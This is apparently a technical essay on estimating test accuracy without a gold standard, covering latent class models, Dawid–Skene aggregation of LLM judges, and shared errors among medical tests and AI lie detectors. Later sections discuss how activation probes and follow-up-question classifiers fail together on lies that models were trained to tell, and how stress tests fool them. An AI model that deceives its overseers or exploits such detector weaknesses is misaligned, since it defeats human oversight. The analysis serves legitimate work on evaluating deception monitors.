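A confusion matrix assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every case in a category. But some patients are borderline and some lies are subtle, and most raters will struggle with the same ones. Suppose three raters are each right on 95% of easy cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and guess on the rest. Their average accuracy is 86%. If they erred independently at that rate, all three would be wrong on about 0.3% of cases. Instead, all three are wrong on about 2.5%, and the method would assign near-certainty to the wrong answer in most of those cases.

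*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model by giving each item its own difficulty, power to separate good raters from poor ones, and chance of a correct guess. This is more realistic, but it adds unknowns to a model that already has many.

Repeated ratings by one person raise a similar problem. The method treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings of a patient as independent given the patient's true category. If the same feature of the patient's form misled him each time, the second and third ratings added little information.

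### Language models as judges

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested the method on five language models that scored summaries, dialogue replies and translations. Ahn measured success by the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly.

| | Items in full set | Full set: simple mean | Full set: Dawid–Skene | 50 items: simple mean | 50 items: Dawid–Skene |
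|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Dialogue | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.678 |
| Translation | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.402 | 0.399 |

The Dawid–Skene method beat the simple mean on every full set, but most of its advantage disappeared with 50 items. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells. With 50 summaries, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% in the full set. Ahn's alternative describes each judge with five numbers instead of 25 and did better than Dawid–Skene at both sizes. Truth detectors that give only a yes or no would be less affected by small samples, because each needs just two error rates.

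*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that language-model judges have overlapping training data and similar designs, so they may also share mistakes.

### Assuming that raters beat chance

With two categories, the model fits the ratings equally well if the labels are swapped. Four categories can be labeled in 24 ways, so users need an assumption about the raters to choose among them. Starting from majority vote and using Pullin and colleagues' prior both assume that raters are usually right.

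Studies of language-model judges make the same assumption in several ways:

- Ahn requires every judge's scores to rise with quality. The software also reverses the whole scale if the result correlates negatively with the simple mean.
- *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to yes/no verdicts and chooses the labelling that agrees better with majority vote. Its purpose is to find items on which the verdict is uncertain, and switching the labels does not affect that.
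- Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove that a ranking of models and its exact reverse fit the data equally well if every judge's reliability also changes sign. They make all reliabilities positive by convention, and say that language-model judges rarely behave adversarially.

But a judge can do worse than chance without being adversarial, if it finds the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones.

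### When judges do worse than chance

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the assumption against human labels. Seven openly available models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, rating each answer ten times. The researchers used three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, and analysed easier and harder questions separately. This gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and difficulty level.

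Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent class model to one judge at a time, treating its ten ratings as if they came from ten raters with the same accuracy. The standard version assumes that those ratings are independent once the truth is fixed, but the judges mostly gave the same rating each time. On the easier questions, ten ratings carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. The standard model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy, so it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

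Their beta-binomial model gives each answer its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities vary around one average for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and one extra parameter measures how much they vary. Estimating this parameter raises the minimum number of ratings per answer from three to five, though five are not enough for a few exceptional parameter values.

The model's success depended mainly on the judge's J. Its mean AUROC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.963 when J was above 0.8, 0.851 when J was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.701 when J was between 0.2 and 0.5. When J was below 0.2, the mean AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance.

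In seven settings, J was zero or negative. All seven involved the harder questions without a reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. Perhaps the judges accepted wrong answers that resembled their own mistakes. The researchers also refitted the model with the true labels of 10% of the answers:

| | J above 0 (35 settings) | J zero or below (7 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC without labels | 0.811 | 0.368 |
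| AUROC with 10% labelled | 0.753 | 0.406 |
| Error in prevalence without labels | 0.122 | 0.273 |
| Error in prevalence with 10% labelled | 0.027 | 0.040 |

An AUROC of 0.368 means that the model tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. The model can separate the two groups, but it must assume that J is positive, so it labels the group with more acceptances "correct". Each answer's probability p of being correct becomes 1 − p, which reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. In a simulation with a J of −0.30, the AUROC was 0.72 with labels and 0.27 without them, close to the 0.28 that an exact reversal would give.

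Surprisingly, labels reduced the AUROC in the 35 settings where the assumption held. The labelled version no longer required J to be positive, and when J is small, a few labels can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. In settings with a J of about 0.16, six of the 15 fits with only five to seven labelled answers reversed the ranking. Labels also provide little information about other individual answers if the judge treats correct and incorrect ones almost alike.

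Prevalence is easier to estimate, because the labelled answers measure it directly. But the improvement in the table is somewhat exaggerated, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones nearly matched the share in the whole sample. An evaluator could not do this without already knowing the truth.

Several detectors could fail in the same way. Suppose two have a J of −0.30 on a new kind of lie, a third has a J of 0.60, and 20% of responses are lies. An evaluator who assumes that most detectors beat chance would wrongly conclude that 80% of responses are lies, that the first two detectors have a J of 0.30, and that the third, the only useful one, has a J of −0.60.

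### Ranking models with graded scores

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, study whether judges of unknown accuracy can still rank models correctly. With two grades, such as right and wrong, one judge is enough if it beats chance and is equally accurate on every model's answers. The share of a model's answers that the judge accepts is then 1 − Sp + J × (share correct), which rises with the true share, so even a poor judge gives the correct order. If a judge may treat its own answers differently from other models' answers, the result requires at least two judges and four models.

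With three or more grades, this guarantee fails. Suppose a judge gives models X and Y these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as scored | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Y, as scored | 25% | 55% | 20% | 1.95 |
| X, if the judge is too strict | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 |
| Y, if the judge is too strict | 25% | 35% | 40% | 2.15 |

If the judge is perfect, X is better. The last two rows show the true grades if the judge marks half of all top answers down to 2 and makes no other mistakes, in which case Y is better. The judge treats both models alike in each case, and the observed scores are the same in both cases, so more answers would not show which model is better.

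Vossler and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any number of judges when only the overall distribution of each judge's scores is used. This is consistent with Kruskal's theorem, which also uses how often each combination of scores occurs on the same answer.

Vossler and colleagues let the judges' accuracy differ more and more between models, then compared the new rankings with the original ones on five benchmarks. The correlation stayed above 0.95 on three benchmarks but fell to 0.77 and 0.86 on the other two.

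Unless belief comes in degrees, a response is either a lie or not, so the result for two grades applies to truth detectors. It requires equal accuracy, which is hard to achieve because a detector's accuracy can vary widely between models, as the Apollo probe's did. Suppose one model lies in 30% of its responses and a detector catches 90% of those lies, while another lies in 40% and the detector catches half. With 5% false alarms on both, the detector would flag 30.5% of the first model's responses and 23% of the second's, so the more honest model would look worse.

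### Checking whether truth detectors beat chance

Agreement among detectors cannot show that they beat chance. But if an evaluator can establish that one detector beats chance, and the detectors' errors are independent, the evaluator can tell whether each of the others is better or worse than chance from the sign of its covariance with that detector.

Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample before relying on a model fitted without labels. The sample can be small if the detector is reasonably good. A detector that is right on 65% of lies and 65% of honest responses has a J of 0.30. With 20 labelled examples of each, the standard error is about 0.15, so the estimate would typically be two standard errors above zero. If the detector were right on only 52% of each, it would take about 1,250 examples of each to get an estimate that far above zero in standard errors.

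Evaluators can also check the sign of J without labeling individual responses. If they change the prompts so that a model lies more often, the share of responses that a detector flags should change by J times the increase in the lie rate. A rise would suggest that J is positive, and a fall that it is negative. But the prompts could also affect the detector directly, for instance if it had learned to react to threats or role-play.

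Both checks apply only to the kind of lie the evaluators used. The Apollo probe and the follow-up-question classifier would have passed them easily on Cooney and colleagues' prompted lies, but did little or no better than chance on the trained lies.

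## Conditional independence and what happens when it fails

The three-test solution, the Hui–Walter design and the Dawid–Skene method all assume that tests err independently within each true class. When tests share errors, the estimates can be badly wrong even though the model fits the data perfectly.

### What the assumption requires

Tests are conditionally independent if, once a person's true condition is fixed, one test's result carries no information about the others' results. For three tests, with D for the true condition and T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the results, this means that

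P(T₁, T₂, T₃ | D) = P(T₁ | D) × P(T₂ | D) × P(T₃ | D)

for every combination of results, among the sick and among the healthy.

Plain independence is the same equation without D, and useful tests never satisfy it. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, test 1 was positive for 26% and test 2 for 20%. If the results were independent, both tests would be positive for 0.26 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 520 people, but the actual number was 1,480. The disease accounts for the whole excess. Both tests were positive for 1,440 of the 2,000 sick people and 40 of the 8,000 healthy people, which are exactly the numbers that independence within each group gives: 0.90 × 0.80 × 2,000 and 0.10 × 0.05 × 8,000.

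Strong agreement between two tests is therefore not evidence against conditional independence. High accuracy is not evidence for it either, since two very accurate tests may make their few mistakes on the same people.

The covariance between two tests within a class measures how far they depart from conditional independence. Among the sick, it is the share positive on both tests minus Se₁ × Se₂, the product of the tests' sensitivities. Its maximum is min(Se₁, Se₂) − Se₁ × Se₂, reached when the more sensitive test catches every sick person the other catches.

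### Why medical tests share errors

The most obvious cause of conditional dependence is that two tests detect the same substance or closely related ones. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe four HIV tests, two of which detect antibodies to the proteins p24 and gp120. Infected people produce antibodies to both proteins in closely related ways, so someone with a weak response to one may well have a weak response to the other.

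Tests that use different methods can still miss the same mild cases. Doctors can test for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, by detecting the parasite's proteins or by searching a specimen for the parasite. Both methods are more likely to succeed when the patient carries many parasites. In children with tuberculosis, culture, microscopy and a DNA test all detect the disease more often when there are more bacteria. A skin test may detect it less often in children with many bacteria, because a heavy infection can weaken the skin's reaction, and its covariance with the other tests is then negative.

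People without the disease can also have features that mislead several tests at once. Koukounari and colleagues give the example of urogenital schistosomiasis, a worm infection that can cause blood in the urine and pain on urination. Chlamydia can cause some of the same symptoms, so a person without worms might answer "yes" to several questions meant to detect them. If two tests use the same specimen, contamination can mislead both. Koukounari and colleagues add that a nurse who administers several tests may influence all the results in the same way.

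### Shared errors in the three-test example

Suppose that tests 1 and 2 in the earlier example tend to err on the same people, with an error covariance of 0.03 among both the sick and the healthy. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Each test keeps its sensitivity and specificity, but the number of sick people missed by both tests rises from 40 to 100 out of 2,000, and the number of healthy people wrongly flagged by both rises from 40 to 280 out of 8,000.

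The covariance between tests 1 and 2 in the whole population rises from 0.096 to 0.126, while the other two covariances and the third central moment, T, stay the same. An investigator who assumes conditional independence and follows the earlier steps gets 0.175 for π(1 − π) instead of 0.16, and so estimates the prevalence at 0.226. The second column of results below gives the rest of the solution. The last two columns give the solutions when the tests share errors in only one class, with a covariance of 0.06 among the sick or 0.03 among the healthy.

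| | Truth | Shared errors in both classes | Among the sick only | Among the healthy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.182 | 0.238 |
| Test 1: Se / Sp | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Test 2: Se / Sp | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.99 |
| Test 3: Se / Sp | 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.85 |

When tests 1 and 2 share errors in both classes, they look better than they are, and test 3, which is independent, looks worse. Test 1's J rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and test 2's from 0.75 to 0.82, while test 3's falls from 0.55 to 0.46. All of these solutions reproduce the eight observed counts exactly, so the investigator could not detect the problem from the data.

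The model goes wrong because it can explain agreement only by the hidden class. It treats the extra agreement between tests 1 and 2 as a sign that both track the disease closely. Test 3, which agrees with them no more than before, then seems to track it poorly. The formula for test 3 shows the same thing:

J₃² = c₁₃ × c₂₃ / (c₁₂ × π(1 − π)).

The inflated covariance c₁₂ is in the denominator of the formula for J₃, so it lowers J₃. It is in the numerator of the formulas for J₁ and J₂.

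When tests 1 and 2 share errors only among the sick, the model in effect moves about 180 sick people into the healthy class, most of them missed by both tests. The sick people who remain are easier to detect, so the estimated sensitivities of both tests rise. Test 3 still flags 70% of the people who moved, and these correct results now count as false positives. When tests 1 and 2 share errors only among the healthy, the model moves about 380 healthy people into the sick class, most of them wrongly flagged by both tests.

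The model can also be far too confident about individuals. With shared errors in both classes, 688 people are positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on test 3. The model gives each of them a 99% probability of being sick, but only 450 of them (65%) are.

In the extreme case, test 2 copies every result of test 1. The model would then estimate a sensitivity and specificity of 1.00 for both tests and a prevalence of 26%. It would in effect use test 1 as the gold standard for test 3, whose sensitivity would appear to be 0.53.

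Simulations with more tests give similar results. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated results for four tests, two of which shared errors among the sick, and fitted a model that assumed independence. Across 504 combinations of prevalence, accuracy, dependence and sample size, the model overestimated the sensitivities of those two tests by a median of 0.094, and in some data sets by almost 0.40. It tended to underestimate the prevalence and the other two tests' specificities, as in the third column of results above.

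The model's 95% intervals for the two inflated sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### When every test looks too good

In the invented example, one test suffers while the others benefit. In practice, all of them may benefit. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives conditions under which this must happen. He distinguishes the hidden class that the model constructs from the true class that investigators care about. Building on an earlier result by Uebersax, he shows that the model cannot overstate any test's error rates if two conditions hold:

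1. Each test does at least as well as chance at identifying the hidden class.
2. Once the hidden class is known, the true class carries no further information about the test results.

Truly healthy people are a mixture of people in the model's "healthy" class and people in its "sick" class. Their false-positive rate is therefore a weighted average of the shares testing positive in those two classes. The model's estimate of that rate is the lower of the two shares, so it cannot exceed the true rate. The same argument applies to missed cases.

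Spencer illustrates the result with the three hearing tests mentioned earlier, which investigators could check against a gold standard. Converted from his error rates, the figures are:

| | Se: gold standard | Se: latent class | Sp: gold standard | Sp: latent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 66.4% | 84.1% | 59.9% | 87.1% |
| Test 2 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| Test 3 | 75.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% | 68.8% |

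The true values of J are between 0.21 and 0.27, which makes these poor tests, but the latent class model gives values between 0.59 and 0.71, which would make them decent.

Another of Spencer's examples comes from a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau. They asked each graduate three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and checked the answers against the university's records. On the first question, 26.2% of those with such a grade failed to report it, but the latent class model's estimate was 2.1%. On the third question, the two figures were 25.0% and 1.2%. This is probably because people who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, answered both of these questions the same way, so the model could not distinguish them from people with good records.

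However, Spencer's second condition is strict, and it fails in the invented example. When tests 1 and 2 share errors among the sick only, the model's "healthy" class includes about 180 sick people. Test 3 flags 70% of them but only 15% of the truly healthy, so true status still helps predict test 3's result within that class, and the model underestimates the test's specificity. Spencer also constructs a case in which another characteristic determines the test result, and the model estimates a false-positive rate near 100% when the true rate is about 50%. Investigators therefore cannot treat latent class estimates as upper limits on accuracy unless they have reason to think the condition holds.

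In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes conclude that the three-test formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

### Models that allow dependence

Investigators can estimate the covariance within a class instead of assuming it is zero. In *Bayesian Approaches To Modeling The Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, Dendukuri (1998) notes that several researchers, including Vacek in 1985, had already shown that ignoring dependence biases the estimates. She developed two models that allow for dependence.

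The first adds a covariance term for each pair of tests. For tests 1 and 2 among the sick, with covariance c, the four probabilities become:

| | Test 2 positive | Test 2 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 positive | Se₁ × Se₂ + c | Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) − c |
| Test 1 negative | (1 − Se₁) × Se₂ − c | (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) + c |

The row and column totals are the same as before, so each test keeps its sensitivity and only the overlap between the two tests changes.

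The difficulty is the number of unknowns. With k tests there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs one covariance among the sick and another among the healthy.

| Number of tests | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, every pair dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With three tests, investigators cannot estimate even one covariance from the data alone. With four, they can estimate a few, but they must decide in advance which covariances to leave out. Dendukuri notes that traditional methods need at least four tests when errors are correlated. Her Bayesian method also works with two or three, because experts' priors supply the missing information.

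Her second model builds on one that Qu, Tan and Kutner published in 1996. It gives each person a hidden score z, which varies between people in a bell-shaped curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among the sick, z might represent how severe the disease is. A sick person's chance of testing positive on test j is

Φ(αⱼ + βⱼ × z),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal curve. The constant αⱼ determines how sensitive the test is for a typical patient, and βⱼ determines how much its sensitivity depends on severity. If βⱼ is zero for every test, their errors are independent. The model has a corresponding formula for false positives among the healthy.

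Suppose two tests both have an α of 1.19 and a β of 1. Each would detect 88% of patients with an average score but only 58% of those one standard deviation below average. Each test's overall sensitivity is 80%. If their errors were independent, 4% of patients would test negative on both. Because the tests tend to miss the same mild cases, about 9% do.

A single score involves far fewer unknowns than a full set of covariances, but it can't represent every pattern of correlation. In the leishmaniasis data, the two antibody tests are probably correlated because both depend on the patient's antibody level, and the other two tests because both depend on the number of parasites. Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) point out that one score cannot represent two separate correlations like these, while adding a second score makes the model slower and harder to fit.

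They also tested the log-linear model, which describes each dependent pair by an odds ratio and always produces valid probabilities. When they specified the correct pairs, it did much better than a model that assumed independence, though its performance varied. Investigators with real data would first have to know which pairs were dependent.

### Why the data often cannot choose a model

With results from only three tests, an analyst cannot tell shared errors from independent ones, as the invented example showed. Adding tests helps only to a limited extent. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. With few tests, the analyst may not be able to identify the right form by comparing how well the models fit.

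They compared the hidden-score model with one in which some people are so clearly sick or healthy that every test classifies them correctly, while errors on everyone else are independent. According to Koukounari and colleagues, these models are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few studies have that many.

The melioidosis data show how much estimates can depend on which correlations a model allows. When Keddie and colleagues allowed the antibody tests to be correlated among infected patients, among uninfected patients, or among both, they estimated ELISA's specificity at 97%, 88% and 95% respectively. For another antibody test, IgG ICT, the estimates were 74%, 62% and 65%. The first two models predicted the data almost as well as the third.

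Investigators often start with a model that assumes independence, look for signs of poor fit, and then add a dependence term for any pair of tests that fits badly. Okkaoglu and colleagues tested this strategy in 2024 using chi-squared statistics, which compare observed and predicted counts, and residual correlations, which compare the observed and predicted correlations for each pair of tests. The independence model was wrong in every data set because tests 1 and 2 always shared errors. The checks detected a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of data sets, depending on the method. With 500 people, the range was 42% to 59%. Okkaoglu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by van Smeden and colleagues that these checks can have little power when samples are small.

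The checks were worse at finding which tests were responsible:

| | Flagged tests 1 and 2 (dependent) | Flagged tests 3 and 4 (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| Pairwise chi-squared (χ²) | 10.3% | 49.5% |

This seems to happen because the model adjusts its estimates to fit the pair of tests that agree most. In one setting, half the people were sick and all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Without shared errors, each pair of tests would have agreed on 82% of people. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%, and the fitted model predicted 86%. The misfit was larger for tests 3 and 4, which had no shared errors. The model predicted that they would agree on 79% of people, but they actually agreed on 82%.

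Stronger dependence made the checks less reliable. When the correlation between tests 1 and 2 among the sick rose from 0.5 to 0.9, residual correlations identified that pair in 9.2% of data sets instead of 15.3%, and wrongly identified tests 3 and 4 in 74.3% instead of 54.8%. The checks worked properly in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, because the model then fitted the more accurate pair first. An investigator without a gold standard cannot know whether the data come from such a setting.

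Adding tests also spreads the data more thinly. Five tests can produce 32 patterns of results and ten can produce 1,024, most of which would not occur in a study of a few hundred patients. Goetghebeur, Liinev and colleagues (2000), in *Diagnostic test analyses in search of their gold standard*, found that as they included more tests, fit statistics that should have agreed began to differ, and the fitting procedure eventually failed to converge.

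### Remedies and their limits

Investigators can remove one cause of shared errors by choosing tests that work in different ways, but those tests may still all miss mild cases. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* treats tests based on different biological principles as conditionally independent, and gives the example of finding a tumour by physical examination, by imaging and by examining tissue under a microscope. That assumption is too strong, because a very small tumour could escape all three methods. Similarly, the two parasite tests for leishmaniasis work differently, but both depend on how many parasites there are.

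When dependence seems possible, allowing for it is usually safer. In Keddie and colleagues' simulations, four antibody tests shared errors among infected people and a fifth test, resembling culture, did not. A model that ignored this dependence underestimated the fifth test's specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 8% of the time. Allowing for dependence among infected people when there was none increased the uncertainty of the estimates by no more than 2%. But even the model that ignored dependence did better than one that treated the fifth test as a gold standard.

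Priors can make a dependence model usable with few tests, although the estimates then depend partly on the priors, as they did for the Cambodian refugees. Okkaoglu and colleagues' 2026 study examined shrinkage priors for cases where nobody knows which tests share errors. The model includes a dependence term for every pair of tests, and the priors pull each term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors in only one class, but the fitting procedure often failed to converge when the pattern was more complex.

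The most convincing remedy is to test some of the people with a gold standard. In a follow-up to their 2004 paper, Albert and Dodd developed models that combine these verified cases with the rest. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

The invented example suggests why. The independence model predicts that almost all of the 688 people positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on test 3 are sick. If investigators verified 20 of them, chosen at random, they would expect to find only about 13 sick people, which would make it obvious that the model was wrong.

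Partial verification requires a gold standard that investigators can apply to at least some people, including difficult cases. They must also choose those people at random, or at least with known probabilities. If they verified only the cases that were easy to settle, they would learn only about errors on easy cases. When the disease is rare, a purely random sample can contain too few sick people to be useful. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 500 would include about five. Investigators would do better to verify a larger share of people with at least one positive result and correct for the unequal sampling in the analysis.

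Better reporting lets readers judge a model's assumptions, though it cannot make them true. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (van Smeden et al., 2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed two classes and independent errors. More than a quarter reported nothing that would let readers check the model's assumptions or performance. Bayesian latent class studies now have a reporting guideline, STARD-BLCM.

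### Three tests for the same antibodies

*Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* (Norman, Bassabi-Alladjie and colleagues, October 2026) shows how hard the problem remains even when investigators discuss it openly. The study evaluated three tests for onchocerciasis, or river blindness, which is caused by a parasitic worm that blackflies transmit. Health programmes treat whole communities with drugs and need to know when they can stop. For that decision, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a test with a sensitivity of at least 89% and a specificity of at least 99.8%.

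All three tests detect antibodies to Ov16, a protein of the worm. SD BIOLINE is already on sale, while GADx and DDTD are new. DDTD also looks for antibodies to a second protein and counts as positive only if it finds both. The researchers used results from 3,040 people in Mozambique, Ghana and Benin. They fitted a latent class model in which prevalence could differ between countries but each test's accuracy could not. In their main models, they used two different priors for SD BIOLINE's accuracy and then no informative prior at all:

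| | Manufacturer's prior | Prior from field studies | No informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD BIOLINE: Se / Sp | 90.1% / 98.1% | 87.0% / 98.1% | 92.7% / 98.0% |
| DDTD: Se / Sp | 87.6% / 98.7% | 86.6% / 98.7% | 88.4% / 98.7% |
| GADx: Se / Sp | 92.4% / 98.7% | 92.0% / 98.8% | 92.8% / 98.6% |

(The abstract gives SD BIOLINE's sensitivity with the field prior as 83.2%, but in the full results this is the lower end of the 95% interval.)

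GADx met the WHO's sensitivity threshold in every model, but no test met the specificity threshold. Norman and colleagues conclude that none of the tests may yet be suitable on its own for deciding when to stop treatment.

All the models assumed conditional independence. Norman and colleagues argue that the tests share few practical sources of error. Health workers ran GADx and DDTD on blood from a finger prick, while laboratory staff ran SD BIOLINE on dried blood spots. But they acknowledge that all three tests detect the same antibody response, so a person with few antibodies could test negative on more than one. They did not try a model that allowed for dependence, because they considered three tests too few to support it.

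Pooling three countries may allow more checks of the model than this suggests. Three tests in three populations yield 21 free frequencies, and the model has nine unknowns. If accuracy is constant across the countries, there is some scope to compare observed counts with predicted ones, or to allow for dependence between one pair of tests. The scope is limited, though, because prevalence in Benin was below 1%, so its data contain almost no information about sensitivity.

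One result suggests that shared errors may matter. Without an informative prior, the model estimated SD BIOLINE's sensitivity at 92.7%, whereas the priors were centred on 81.1% and 74.8%. If all three tests missed the same people with few antibodies, the model would count those people as unexposed and overestimate the test's sensitivity. The gap does not prove that this happened, because the earlier figures came from other populations and reference standards.

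Norman and colleagues argue that any dependence between the tests would be positive and would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Their estimates would then be upper limits, and their conclusion that no test is specific enough would still stand. They cite Keddie and colleagues, but those simulations underestimated specificity for the fifth test, which shared no errors with the others. The argument holds if all three onchocerciasis tests share errors to a similar degree, but it could fail if two of them share more errors with each other than with the third.

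GADx and DDTD are the pair most likely to violate conditional independence, because both used finger-prick blood. SD BIOLINE is known to do worse on fresh blood than on dried spots, and the new tests might have a similar weakness. If both missed some exposed people whom SD BIOLINE detected, the model could wrongly count SD BIOLINE's correct positives as false positives.

Even so, the conclusion about specificity probably holds. With the field prior, the model implies roughly 50 false positives on SD BIOLINE among about 2,700 unexposed people. The test would meet the WHO's threshold only if all but about five of those 50 were in fact exposed people whom the other two tests had missed, which seems unlikely.

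The ranking of the tests is less certain, because errors shared by the two new finger-prick tests would inflate their estimated sensitivities relative to SD BIOLINE's. GADx's estimated sensitivity is five percentage points higher than SD BIOLINE's with the field prior, but only 0.1 points higher without an informative prior. If the new tests' errors are modestly dependent, SD BIOLINE, run on dried blood spots, could therefore be the most sensitive of the three.

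## Whether AI truth detectors err independently

Some truth detectors use a model's activations, others its answers to later questions, and others its written text. Because their inputs differ, independent errors are more plausible than among three tests for the same antibody, but every pair of detectors still shares some causes of error.

We have found no study that measures the correlation between truth detectors' errors, though one may exist. Cooney and colleagues report a separate accuracy for each of their four detectors, which does not show whether the detectors miss the same lies. The best available evidence comes from language models that judge other kinds of text.

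### Shared causes of error

Two probes on the same model are the most obvious case of detectors that share errors, because they read the same activations. If those activations contain no trace of a lie, neither probe can detect it. Probes trained on the same faulty labels also share errors. For example, if the labels classify sincere role-play as lying, both probes will learn to flag it and will raise false alarms on the same honest responses.

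Training the probes on different data may not be enough, because different data sets can contain the same misleading pattern. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared eight probes that differed mainly in their training data. It used three tests in which the false answers had a feature that normally accompanies true ones:

- The false answer is the more probable one. The prompt shows earlier questions with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model becomes more likely to answer wrongly.
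- The false answer matches a character's belief. The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but who may or may not say so.
- The false answer follows instructions. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Two probes that treat obedience as a sign of honesty would both miss lies that follow an instruction. But two probes that fail different tests may well err on different responses, so these results don't measure how correlated the probes' errors are. A ninth probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests. Developers can apparently remove some shared causes of error once they have identified them.

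An activation probe and a follow-up-question classifier both depend on the lie leaving a trace in the same model, because the classifier uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", which the model computes from its activations. The standard versions of both are also trained on lies that a prompt encouraged. If lies that a model was trained to tell differ from prompted ones, both detectors can fail together, as they did in Cooney and colleagues' experiments. The Did-You-Lie probe overlaps with the classifier even more, because it reads activations while the model answers a follow-up question, so a model that sticks to its lies when questioned could mislead both.

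A probe and a chain-of-thought judge have less in common. The probe uses the model's activations, while the judge uses its written reasoning and needs no training on labelled lies. The main remaining cause of shared errors is how explicitly the model reasons about lying. The model's activations while it writes an answer depend partly on its preceding reasoning, so an explicit plan to deceive could trigger both detectors, and a lie without one could escape both. Ambiguous cases are another cause. For example, when a model plays a secret agent hiding a security breach, both detectors might flag a story as a lie.

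Two AI judges read the same text, usually under the same instructions, and have overlapping training data. *CARE*, which proposes a method for combining judges' scores, lists verbosity, stylistic preferences and training artefacts among the causes of their correlated errors.

Evaluators can also make detectors' errors dependent by pooling data from different models. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of a strong model's lies and 60% of a weak model's, and err independently on each model. In a sample with equal numbers of lies from the two models, each detector misses 25% of the lies. If their errors were independent across the whole sample, 6.25% of the lies would be missed by both, but because accuracy varies between the models, 8.5% of the lies are missed by both. Evaluators should therefore analyse one model at a time.

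### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

For each judge, Kohli recorded every item as 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right. The correlation between two judges' records is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this average, r, into a number of effective votes for k judges:

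k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Under the formula, the average of nine correlated votes has the same variance as the average of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges would barely help, because with this correlation the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Conditional independence requires judges' errors to be independent within each class. Even if they were, the errors could still be correlated across all items, for example if every judge found contradictions especially hard. But Kohli also calculated effective votes within each of the three classes, and the results ranged from 1.85 to 2.40, so conditional independence clearly fails here.

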